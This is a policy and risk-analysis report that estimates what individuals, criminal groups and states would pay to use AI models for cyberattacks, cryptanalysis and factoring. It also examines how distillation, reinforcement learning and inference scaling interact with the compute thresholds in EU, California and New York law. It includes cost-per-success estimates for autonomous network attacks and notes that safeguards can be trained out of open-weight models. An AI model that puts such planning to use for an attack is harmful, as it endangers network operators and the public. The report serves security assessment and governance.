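A company with millions of customers pays to run its model millions of times, but someone who wants a model to break into a computer network or help make a weapon may need only a few successes. The cost that matters to that person is the cost of one success, including the failed attempts before it. Researchers have published prices, running times or token budgets for a handful of dangerous capabilities, nearly all in cryptography and cybersecurity. They worked on test networks, challenge numbers and codes that nobody relied on, so real attacks could cost more.

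### Finding a flaw for $100,000

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is genuine). The work cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for using its models. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK for use once quantum computers can break today's schemes, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, although the larger keys remain impractical to break. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no data was at risk.

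Anthropic spent about the same amount, $100,000, on a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos Preview produced a billion output tokens, at a cost of about $100 per million output tokens, including the cost of the text it read.

Neither project needed a specialist to direct it. The researcher on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but not in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Checking the results took more skill. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. At $100 an hour, two people working 160 hours each would add $32,000 to the cost. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it worked.

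Finding the HAWK attack cost $100,000, but using it costs much less. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, reports that the code takes a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had set as a challenge. Anyone can now do this without a language model. The $100,000 resembles a training cost in that someone pays it once and every later user benefits. The post adds that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and gives this as a reason to expect more such results from AI.

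However, $100,000 is what a successful project cost. Anthropic also tried other ciphers, and for some it found only improvements of less than tenfold. If one such project in five finds a serious flaw, each flaw costs $500,000 on average.

### A factoring record on idle chips

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with Claude on 19 September. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis works at Anthropic and used idle GPUs, the type of chip that also runs AI models. Claude adapted existing factoring software to these chips. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running at once.

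Anthropic used idle chips, which cost it little beyond the electricity, but an outsider would have to rent chips. The RSA-260 run took an estimated 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at a market price of about $3.40 per chip-hour. RSA-896 would have cost about $890,000 at that price, or about $530,000 at the $2 per chip-hour used in earlier sections.

Almost all of that money would pay for arithmetic that involves no language model. Cheaper tokens would therefore hardly reduce the cost of factoring another number of the same size, but better methods could. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

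### Cyber tasks at rising token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured most directly how much running a model with more compute improves its capabilities. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks and gave them a tool that condensed their history when it grew too long. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations usually allow.

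As in the 2024 experiments, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. The table converts AISI's published figures into gains per tenfold increase in budget. The time horizons come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Like METR's, they are in hours of skilled human work, but they are for an 80% success rate.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Gain per tenfold increase |
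|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (AISI's illustration, not a measurement) | 5% at 2 million tokens | 30% at 50 million | 18 points |
| Tasks solved only with the larger budget | 10 million tokens | 8% more tasks at 50 million | 11% of tasks |
| Time horizon of the leading models | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million | 4.5-fold |
| Time horizon of one recent model | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million | 4-fold |

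These attempts cost very little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, though a few cost nearly $100.

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's illustration, if failed attempts use their whole budget, a success takes up to 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. Several short attempts therefore use fewer tokens per success on tasks that the model sometimes solves quickly, but they don't work on tasks that need a long run. AISI found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose once the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

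"The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours, and reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Its performance was still improving at that limit. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed AISI's other simulated network in 3 of 10.

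If 50 million tokens cost $60, a full attempt on The Last Ones costs $120. Each success costs an average of $400 at the older version's success rate and $200 at the newer one's. Mythos Preview may well have cost more per token than the models behind the $60 figure, but even at five times the price, a success would cost $1,000 to $2,000. An expert paid $100 an hour would earn $2,000 for the same work.

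Real targets are likely to be harder, because AISI gave the models access to the network, included no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The gap in biology

AISI's published series has no comparable figures for biological weapons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results at different token budgets on seven tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. The closest to biology was HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade models' answers to medical questions. AISI reports that every model stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens,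 but that models kept improving well past the usual limits on two of the software and mathematics tests.

HealthBench tests advice to patients and doctors, so it is weak evidence about weapons. But there is reason to expect extra tokens to help less in biology. AISI confirms that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, and a model can't check a laboratory procedure without an experiment, which takes time, equipment and materials. Extra reasoning might still help it combine published knowledge or correct its own mistakes, but only testing it at several token limits would show how much.

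### The barriers besides price

The price of an attempt is only one barrier. An actor must also get a model, find hardware that can hold it, have the skill to direct it and check its results, and get past any safeguards. How high each barrier is depends on where the model comes from.

| Barrier | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | An account, or approval if access is restricted | A free download | A successful theft from the developer |
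| Hardware | The provider supplies it | Rented or bought, unless another company hosts the model | Rented or bought |
| Money per attempt | The provider's price | A host's price, or the cost of hardware | The cost of hardware |
| Skill | Directing the model and checking results | The same, plus running the model if nobody hosts it | The same, plus running the model without the developer's software |
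| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and closed accounts | Users can remove them | Users can remove them |

The hardware barrier is real but not very high. Downing (2026) reports in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* that one company rented four Nvidia H200 chips for $13,200 a month, or about $18 an hour for all four, to run a DeepSeek model. The four chips have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 500 gigabytes of parameters in Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model used as an example in earlier sections. Ignoring other uses of memory, the remaining space would hold the stored values for about 17 agents working with 108,000 tokens each.

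The rental was twice the company's previous bill for Claude, and Downing reports that the rental couldn't match DeepSeek's own list price. A small user seldom has enough simultaneous requests to use the chips well. Output from Kimi K2.6 costs about $12 per million tokens, including the associated reading, according to the Epoch AI figures in the previous section. At that price, $13,200 buys 1.1 billion output tokens. The renter would have to generate about 420 tokens per second, day and night, to match it. A single agent writing 50 tokens per second would cost about $100 per million. An actor who wants nobody else to see the requests may therefore pay several times the market price.

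### The same model with and without restrictions

A provider can control access to a model without changing the cost of running it, as Anthropic does with its most capable models. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos requires approval, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply. Since the parameters are the same, an attempt at a task should take about the same compute on either.

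This barrier exists only while the provider runs the model. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so it can check who the customer is, block an answer, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close an account. Someone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without these controls. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train it again to comply. A provider can tighten its rules the day after it discovers a problem, but a developer cannot take back parameters it has published.

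Restricting one model also doesn't stop competitors from developing the same capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software before others had such models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by 11 June, some people were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. Shah reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests. Even so, its lead over another hosted model was months at most. OpenAI can restrict its own model too, so how long the barrier lasts depends more on when an open-weight equivalent appears.

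### Making up for an older model

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best hosted ones. AISI's figures give a rough idea of how much extra running compute would close that gap in cybersecurity. AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured at 2.5 million tokens per task. A model that is L months behind therefore has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7). From AISI's figures for the leading models, the horizon grows roughly as the token budget to the power 0.65, so

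extra tokens needed = (2^(L/4.7))^(1/0.65)

The table uses the leading models' 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens as the starting point.

| Lag | Older model's horizon at 50 million tokens | Tokens needed to match the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 hours | 2 times as many |
| 6 months | 5.8 hours | 4 times as many |
| 12 months | 2.4 hours | 15 times as many |

Tokens from open-weight models are also cheaper. Kimi K2.6 tokens cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.7 tokens. An actor using a model six months behind might therefore spend about as much per task as one using a leading hosted model.

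This estimate is probably too favourable to the older model, because it assumes that older models gain as much from extra tokens as newer ones. AISI found that they gain less. On The Last Ones, the performance of models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while the newest models improve steeply after a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The trend for models released over the past year is also about 60% steeper when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens. If horizons double every three months, an older model needs about eight times as many tokens to make up a six-month lag. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so an older model may already be good enough for some purposes.

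The cost of running an agent also rises faster than the length of its task. AISI says that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. A 40-hour working week is 40 times as long as an hour, but going from even 9 million tokens to a billion is a 111-fold increase. For an actor with little money, the length of the task may matter more than the age of the model.

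### An individual, a criminal group and a state

The next table shows how many projects each actor could pay for, assuming a budget of $1,000 for an individual, $1 million for a criminal group and $100 million for a state. It uses the costs worked out above, and the last three rows exclude staff costs.

| Project | Cost | Individual | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber attempt, average | $10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
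| A billion output tokens from Kimi K2.6 | $12,000 | None | 83 | 8,300 |
| A search like the one on HAWK | $100,000 | None | 10 | 1,000 |
| A factoring run like RSA-896, on rented chips | $890,000 | None | 1 | About 110 |

An individual can already afford many attempts at short cyber tasks. At Kimi K2.6's price, even a full 100-million-token attempt of the kind AISI made on The Last Ones would cost about $46, though the model may not be able to finish. Lack of skill, the safeguards on hosted models or the limits of open-weight ones are more likely than cost to stop most individuals. An agent that can test its own work requires less skill from its user, who only has to recognise success. But it doesn't provide the network access that AISI gave its models, or help the user avoid being caught.

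A criminal group could afford a HAWK-sized search and hire people to run open-weight models, though getting approval to use Mythos would be harder. The search might still be a poor investment, because the group could spend $500,000 before finding a flaw, and that flaw might not let it steal anything. Cheap attempts on many poorly defended networks would probably suit it better, and running costs limit those attempts the least.

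A state can pay for every project in the table and employ specialists to check the results. It may also own enough chips to avoid renting. The main benefit of stealing a restricted model is that the state gets its capability months before open-weight models catch up, without showing its requests to a foreign company. A state can also train its own model, which costs far more than any project in the table but gives the state lasting control over how the model is used.

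### Are stolen weights worth less?

Ord argues that high running costs make a model's weights (its parameters) less valuable. If developers stopped increasing training compute and instead improved their models by using 100 times as much compute per answer, a thief who wanted to serve millions of people would avoid the training cost but still have to pay for all those answers. Open-weight models also become less attractive when users must supply a lot of compute themselves. In his earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord says the value of avoiding a fixed amount of training was also falling about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improved.

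The company accounts partly support Ord. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI spent 8 to 40 times as much on running GPT-4o in 2024 as on its final training run. A thief who stole the model and served the same customers would have saved only 2–11% of the combined cost of that training run and of running the model. But the thief would also have avoided the cost of the experiments that led to the model. OpenAI spent more on R&D compute that year than on inference, though some of that R&D was for later models. Because Ord compares running costs with training costs alone, he understates how much a commercial rival could gain from theft.

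Ord recognises that misuse may work the other way. An actor that needs only a few successes can afford to spend heavily on each one, so it can use more models. If the running cost of a task rises from 10 cents to $10, a business with a million tasks pays $10 million instead of $100,000, while someone with a single task pays only $10.

AISI's cyber results fit this argument well for recent models. Some tasks became solvable only at the largest budget, which was still cheap. The argument fits older models less well because their scores level off. Ord's example of misuse is a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. The evidence for gains from extra compute is weakest in that area, so extending the argument from cybersecurity to weapons requires separate tests.

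People who think running costs offer little protection also point out that prices fall. AISI warns that capabilities too expensive today may become accessible as tokens get cheaper. At the 5- to 10-fold yearly decline described earlier, an actor who can pay a third of the present price would have to wait six to eight months. An individual with $1,000 who wants to repeat a $100,000 search would have to wait two to three years. "Within months" is therefore right for a criminal group that is slightly short of money, but not for an individual facing a HAWK-sized bill.

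Even those waiting times apply only if the actor can use a model of the required ability at the market price. If the provider restricts the model, the actor must wait for an unrestricted equivalent, however cheap the hosted version becomes. The cost of factoring also falls more slowly. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the cost of a run that is now $890,000 will take nearly nine years to fall to a tenth of that, unless someone finds a better method.

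Defenders can use the delay, although some benefit more than others. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026, before publishing it in July, and nobody had to replace a working system. An organisation with an old, poorly protected network has less time, because attempts like those AISI tested already cost only tens of dollars. AISI advises such organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs.

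## Laws that are triggered by training compute

Several laws place duties on an AI developer only once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP. None of them counts the compute that customers later use to run the model. If extra inference lets a smaller model do what used to require a larger one, these laws could miss models with dangerous abilities. How serious this problem is depends partly on what each law counts as training.

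### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) made a detailed case for using training compute as the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they build it, but they can't test its abilities until afterwards. Outsiders can check the estimate, for instance against records of chip use. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs.

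Heim and Koessler proposed the training compute threshold as a first filter. A model above it would get closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments. The precautions a developer must take would then depend partly on the results, not on the threshold alone.

In its 2025 law, California's legislature similarly told the state officials who review the threshold to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules, also chose training compute partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability.

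### The European Union's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

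Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold, and have to give notice, before training ends. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

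These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

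Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that the provider keeps private. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the provider publishes the data, the compute used to generate it doesn't count, because other developers couldn't tell the data apart from ordinary public text.

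The guidelines let providers leave out evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that only taught people how to train more efficiently. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute at the companies they examined, so much of a developer's R&D compute probably falls outside the count. Providers can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation and a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning.

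Reinforcement learning itself isn't on the list, but the general rule covers it because the model's attempts provide the signal for changing its parameters. Discarded attempts should count too, by analogy with the 100 samples. Running the reward model to score the attempts should presumably also count, even though training the reward model doesn't.

Customers' use of the finished model does not count toward the training compute threshold. But the European Commission adds a provider's later training of a model to that model's total, so an update can push it over the threshold after its release. Providers may estimate the total with an error of up to 30%, and they count every operation equally, however many bits it uses.

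### When a modified model becomes someone else's

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal compute threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

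This substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it can use only a tenth as much.

The one-third rule can also miss modifications that greatly change what a model can do. DeepSeek turned V3, an ordinary chatbot, into R1, a model that reasons at length, using about 6% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training and probably an even smaller share of the FLOP. An outside company that did the same work would not have become a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission could still argue that the company was a provider, because it calls the rule indicative and its underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

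### California, New York and the federal order of 2023

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. It counts compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not compute used to run the model for customers. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer has to decide whether generating data is part of "the original training run".

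Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about it when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents. If such a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Z.ai had $27 million of revenue in half of 2025, so at that size it would have only the first two duties if it trained a model above the threshold.

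California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York has already copied much of it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered models distilled from those, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both the $100 million threshold and the rule on distilled models.

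New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ threshold, counting rule and revenue test as California's law. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so crossing the threshold now mainly triggers disclosure and reporting requirements. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

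President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had earlier used the 10²⁶ threshold, requiring companies to report information about models above it. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

| Law | Compute line | What counts | What is excluded or not mentioned | Status in December 2026 |
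|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data, reinforcement learning under the general rule | Excluded: public synthetic data, evaluations, training of teachers and reward models, customers' use | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus a revenue test for the fuller duties | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Not mentioned: synthetic data, teachers. Excluded: customers' use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
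| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | The same as California's | The same as California's, after the rule on distilled models was dropped | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Training, without a detailed list | Not mentioned: synthetic data, teachers. Excluded: customers' use | Rescinded in January 2025 |

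### The bills before Congress

Federal legislation could still override the state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

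By early December, opinion in Congress had moved towards keeping the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was before the House by July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, isn't formally supporting the new version. The new version would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

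The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, may grow. Compute is one of those inputs, so the government could restrict a developer's training even if it didn't restrict customers' use. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

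### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because newer small models often outperform older large ones. Better data, better training methods and techniques applied when a model runs can all improve it without much extra compute. Researchers also can't predict which abilities will appear at a given number of FLOP, so setting a threshold implies more knowledge than anyone has.

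R1, released a few months later, was built on V3, a model that used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with a generous allowance for post-training, R1's total was less than half of the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of California's. Yet R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o1 on AIME. A law with a compute threshold could therefore exclude a model that matched one of the previous year's leading reasoning models, at least in mathematics.

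Heim and Koessler also accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They disagree with Hooker mainly about whether an imperfect filter is worth having. Selecting a few harmless models wastes some of their developers' time, but a filter that misses a dangerous model fails at its main purpose unless regulators have another way to find it. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. California has no equivalent, although its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

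### A distilled model under each law

Distillation is one of the easiest ways to get a capable model below a training compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then pre-trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The developer uses the teacher to generate 4 trillion tokens of worked answers, trains the student on the better half, and keeps the data private.

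| Step | FLOP | Under the EU guidelines | In California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the answers | 4 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the student on half of them | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 120 × 10²⁴ | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| **Total for the student, without unmentioned steps** | | **10.6 × 10²⁴** | **6.6 × 10²⁴** |

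The student is just above the EU's threshold only because the discarded answers count. If the teacher had written only the 2 trillion tokens that the developer used, the total would have been 8.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. If the developer had published the answers, the total would have been 6.6 × 10²⁴. The permitted 30% error is larger than the difference between the actual total and 8.6 × 10²⁴, so an honest estimate could put the student on either side of the threshold.

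The student is far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, even if the compute used to write the answers counts. New York's original law would probably have covered it, because the distillation costs about $24 million, well above the law's $5 million minimum. This estimate assumes $2 per chip-hour, with 10% utilisation for writing the answers and 25% for training. The amendment therefore removed a rule that would have applied to some small models with abilities learned from a much larger one.

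There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's training. A developer might use one teacher for ten students, and counting its training for each student would put all ten above the threshold, even one that learned only to summarise emails. A company that buys answers from a competitor may also not know how much compute the competitor used to train its model. But without the teacher's training, a distilled model's count reflects little of the research behind its abilities.

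When a model is trained on answers from a competitor's model, counting the compute used to generate those answers makes almost no difference to whether it reaches the EU's threshold. At 2,000 tokens each, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would total 26 billion tokens. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate them, or about 0.05% of the threshold.

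### Models trained mostly by reinforcement learning

All the laws now in force or about to take effect count reinforcement learning in some way, so moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning doesn't take a model outside them. For example, by Epoch AI's estimate of chip time, the pre-training half of xAI's Grok 4 run comes to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation, just below California's threshold. The reinforcement learning adds at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring the total above it.

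California's law doesn't specify whether "computing for reinforcement learning" includes generating the model's attempts or only updating its parameters. Generating the attempts accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model trains once on every attempt, and 40% if the developer discards half of them. Reinforcement learning requires the attempts, so counting them is the more natural reading, but a developer near the law's compute threshold would benefit from counting only the updates.

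Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pre-training because it uses chips at lower utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP of training costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation but $1.1 billion at 5%. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning can therefore spend several times as much as one that relies on pre-training before it reaches the same compute threshold.

A separate problem is deciding who is responsible for a model that two companies trained. Cursor reportedly did about 85% of the total training for Composer 2.5, starting from a base model by Moonshot. If that share is measured in FLOP, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as the original training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so Cursor would qualify.

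Composer 2.5 is probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Its total training compute isn't public, but the same shares allow a rough estimate. If the base model has 32 billion active parameters, like Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6, the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP as long as Moonshot trained the base model on at least 8 trillion tokens. That is quite likely, since Alibaba used 18 trillion for a Qwen model of similar active size. The total would pass 10²⁶ only if Moonshot had used at least 78 trillion tokens, which is much less likely.

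SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that modifies another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. The definition of a frontier model includes compute from both the original training and later modifications. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that another company's training run doesn't count. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

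### Ord's ten-thousandfold example

Ord argues that inference scaling complicates the thresholds even when a law counts all of the training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would be below both the EU's and California's thresholds while matching a model above both. Ord adds that a user could increase inference by an even larger multiple for a few important tasks.

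The example assumes that four orders of magnitude of inference replace three of training. Each tenfold increase in inference then has to be worth about 5.6 times as much training. Ord cites a range of 3 to 10 times, based on the study by Villalobos and Atkinson described earlier. If tenfold inference is worth r times the training, then making up a gap of J times in training takes

extra inference = 10^(log J ÷ log r)

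The table shows how strongly the answer depends on r.

| Gap in training compute | r = 10 | r = 5.6, as in Ord's example | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times the inference | 22 times | 125 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 460 times | 16,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1.9 million times |

Ten thousand is therefore a reasonable middle value if the trade-off continues that far. Of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson measured, only repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute covered a gap in training compute as wide as Ord's, and it would require a million times more inference for Ord's model, rather than 10,000 times more. The other techniques covered 1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute, though the combinations Villalobos and Atkinson expected might just about cover Ord's gap.

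The newest measurements give more support to Ord's rate. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of reasoning models, using 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenth as much training compute. At that ratio, a model with a thousandth of the training compute would need about 3,000 times as many tokens. But this applies only to scores that the less-trained model can reach before it stops improving, and it probably can't match the best scores of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

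How much inference the larger model gets also matters. A small model given many attempts may match a large one that answers once, as it did on easier questions in experiments by Snell and colleagues. But whoever has the large model can also give it many attempts.

The cost of extra inference makes the example less practical for a company with many customers, but hardly matters to someone with one important task. With 10,000 times more inference, Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP for a chatbot reply rises to 10¹⁸. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that reply costs about $6, and one with a million times more inference costs about $560. Over a billion replies, using 10,000 times more inference would take an extra 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as training the larger model. A popular chatbot could reach that within days, so its developer would save compute by training a larger model and exceeding the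 legal threshold. An attacker with a hundred tasks would pay about $600 for the same increase in inference per task.

Inference scaling therefore makes the thresholds less precise, though still useful. For most techniques, the evidence supports a shift of one to one and a half orders of magnitude. With more inference compute, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP might, on suitable tasks, perform like one trained with 10²⁶ that answers briefly. The evidence supports a shift of three orders of magnitude only where answers are easy to check. That includes parts of cybersecurity, which is a serious weakness for laws that list cyberattacks among the catastrophes they are meant to prevent.

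### Do the most capable models still cross the lines?

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference scaling, and he expects the most capable models to keep using large amounts of compute. AISI's cyber tests support this, since newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Training compute remains a useful guide for identifying the few developers at the frontier.

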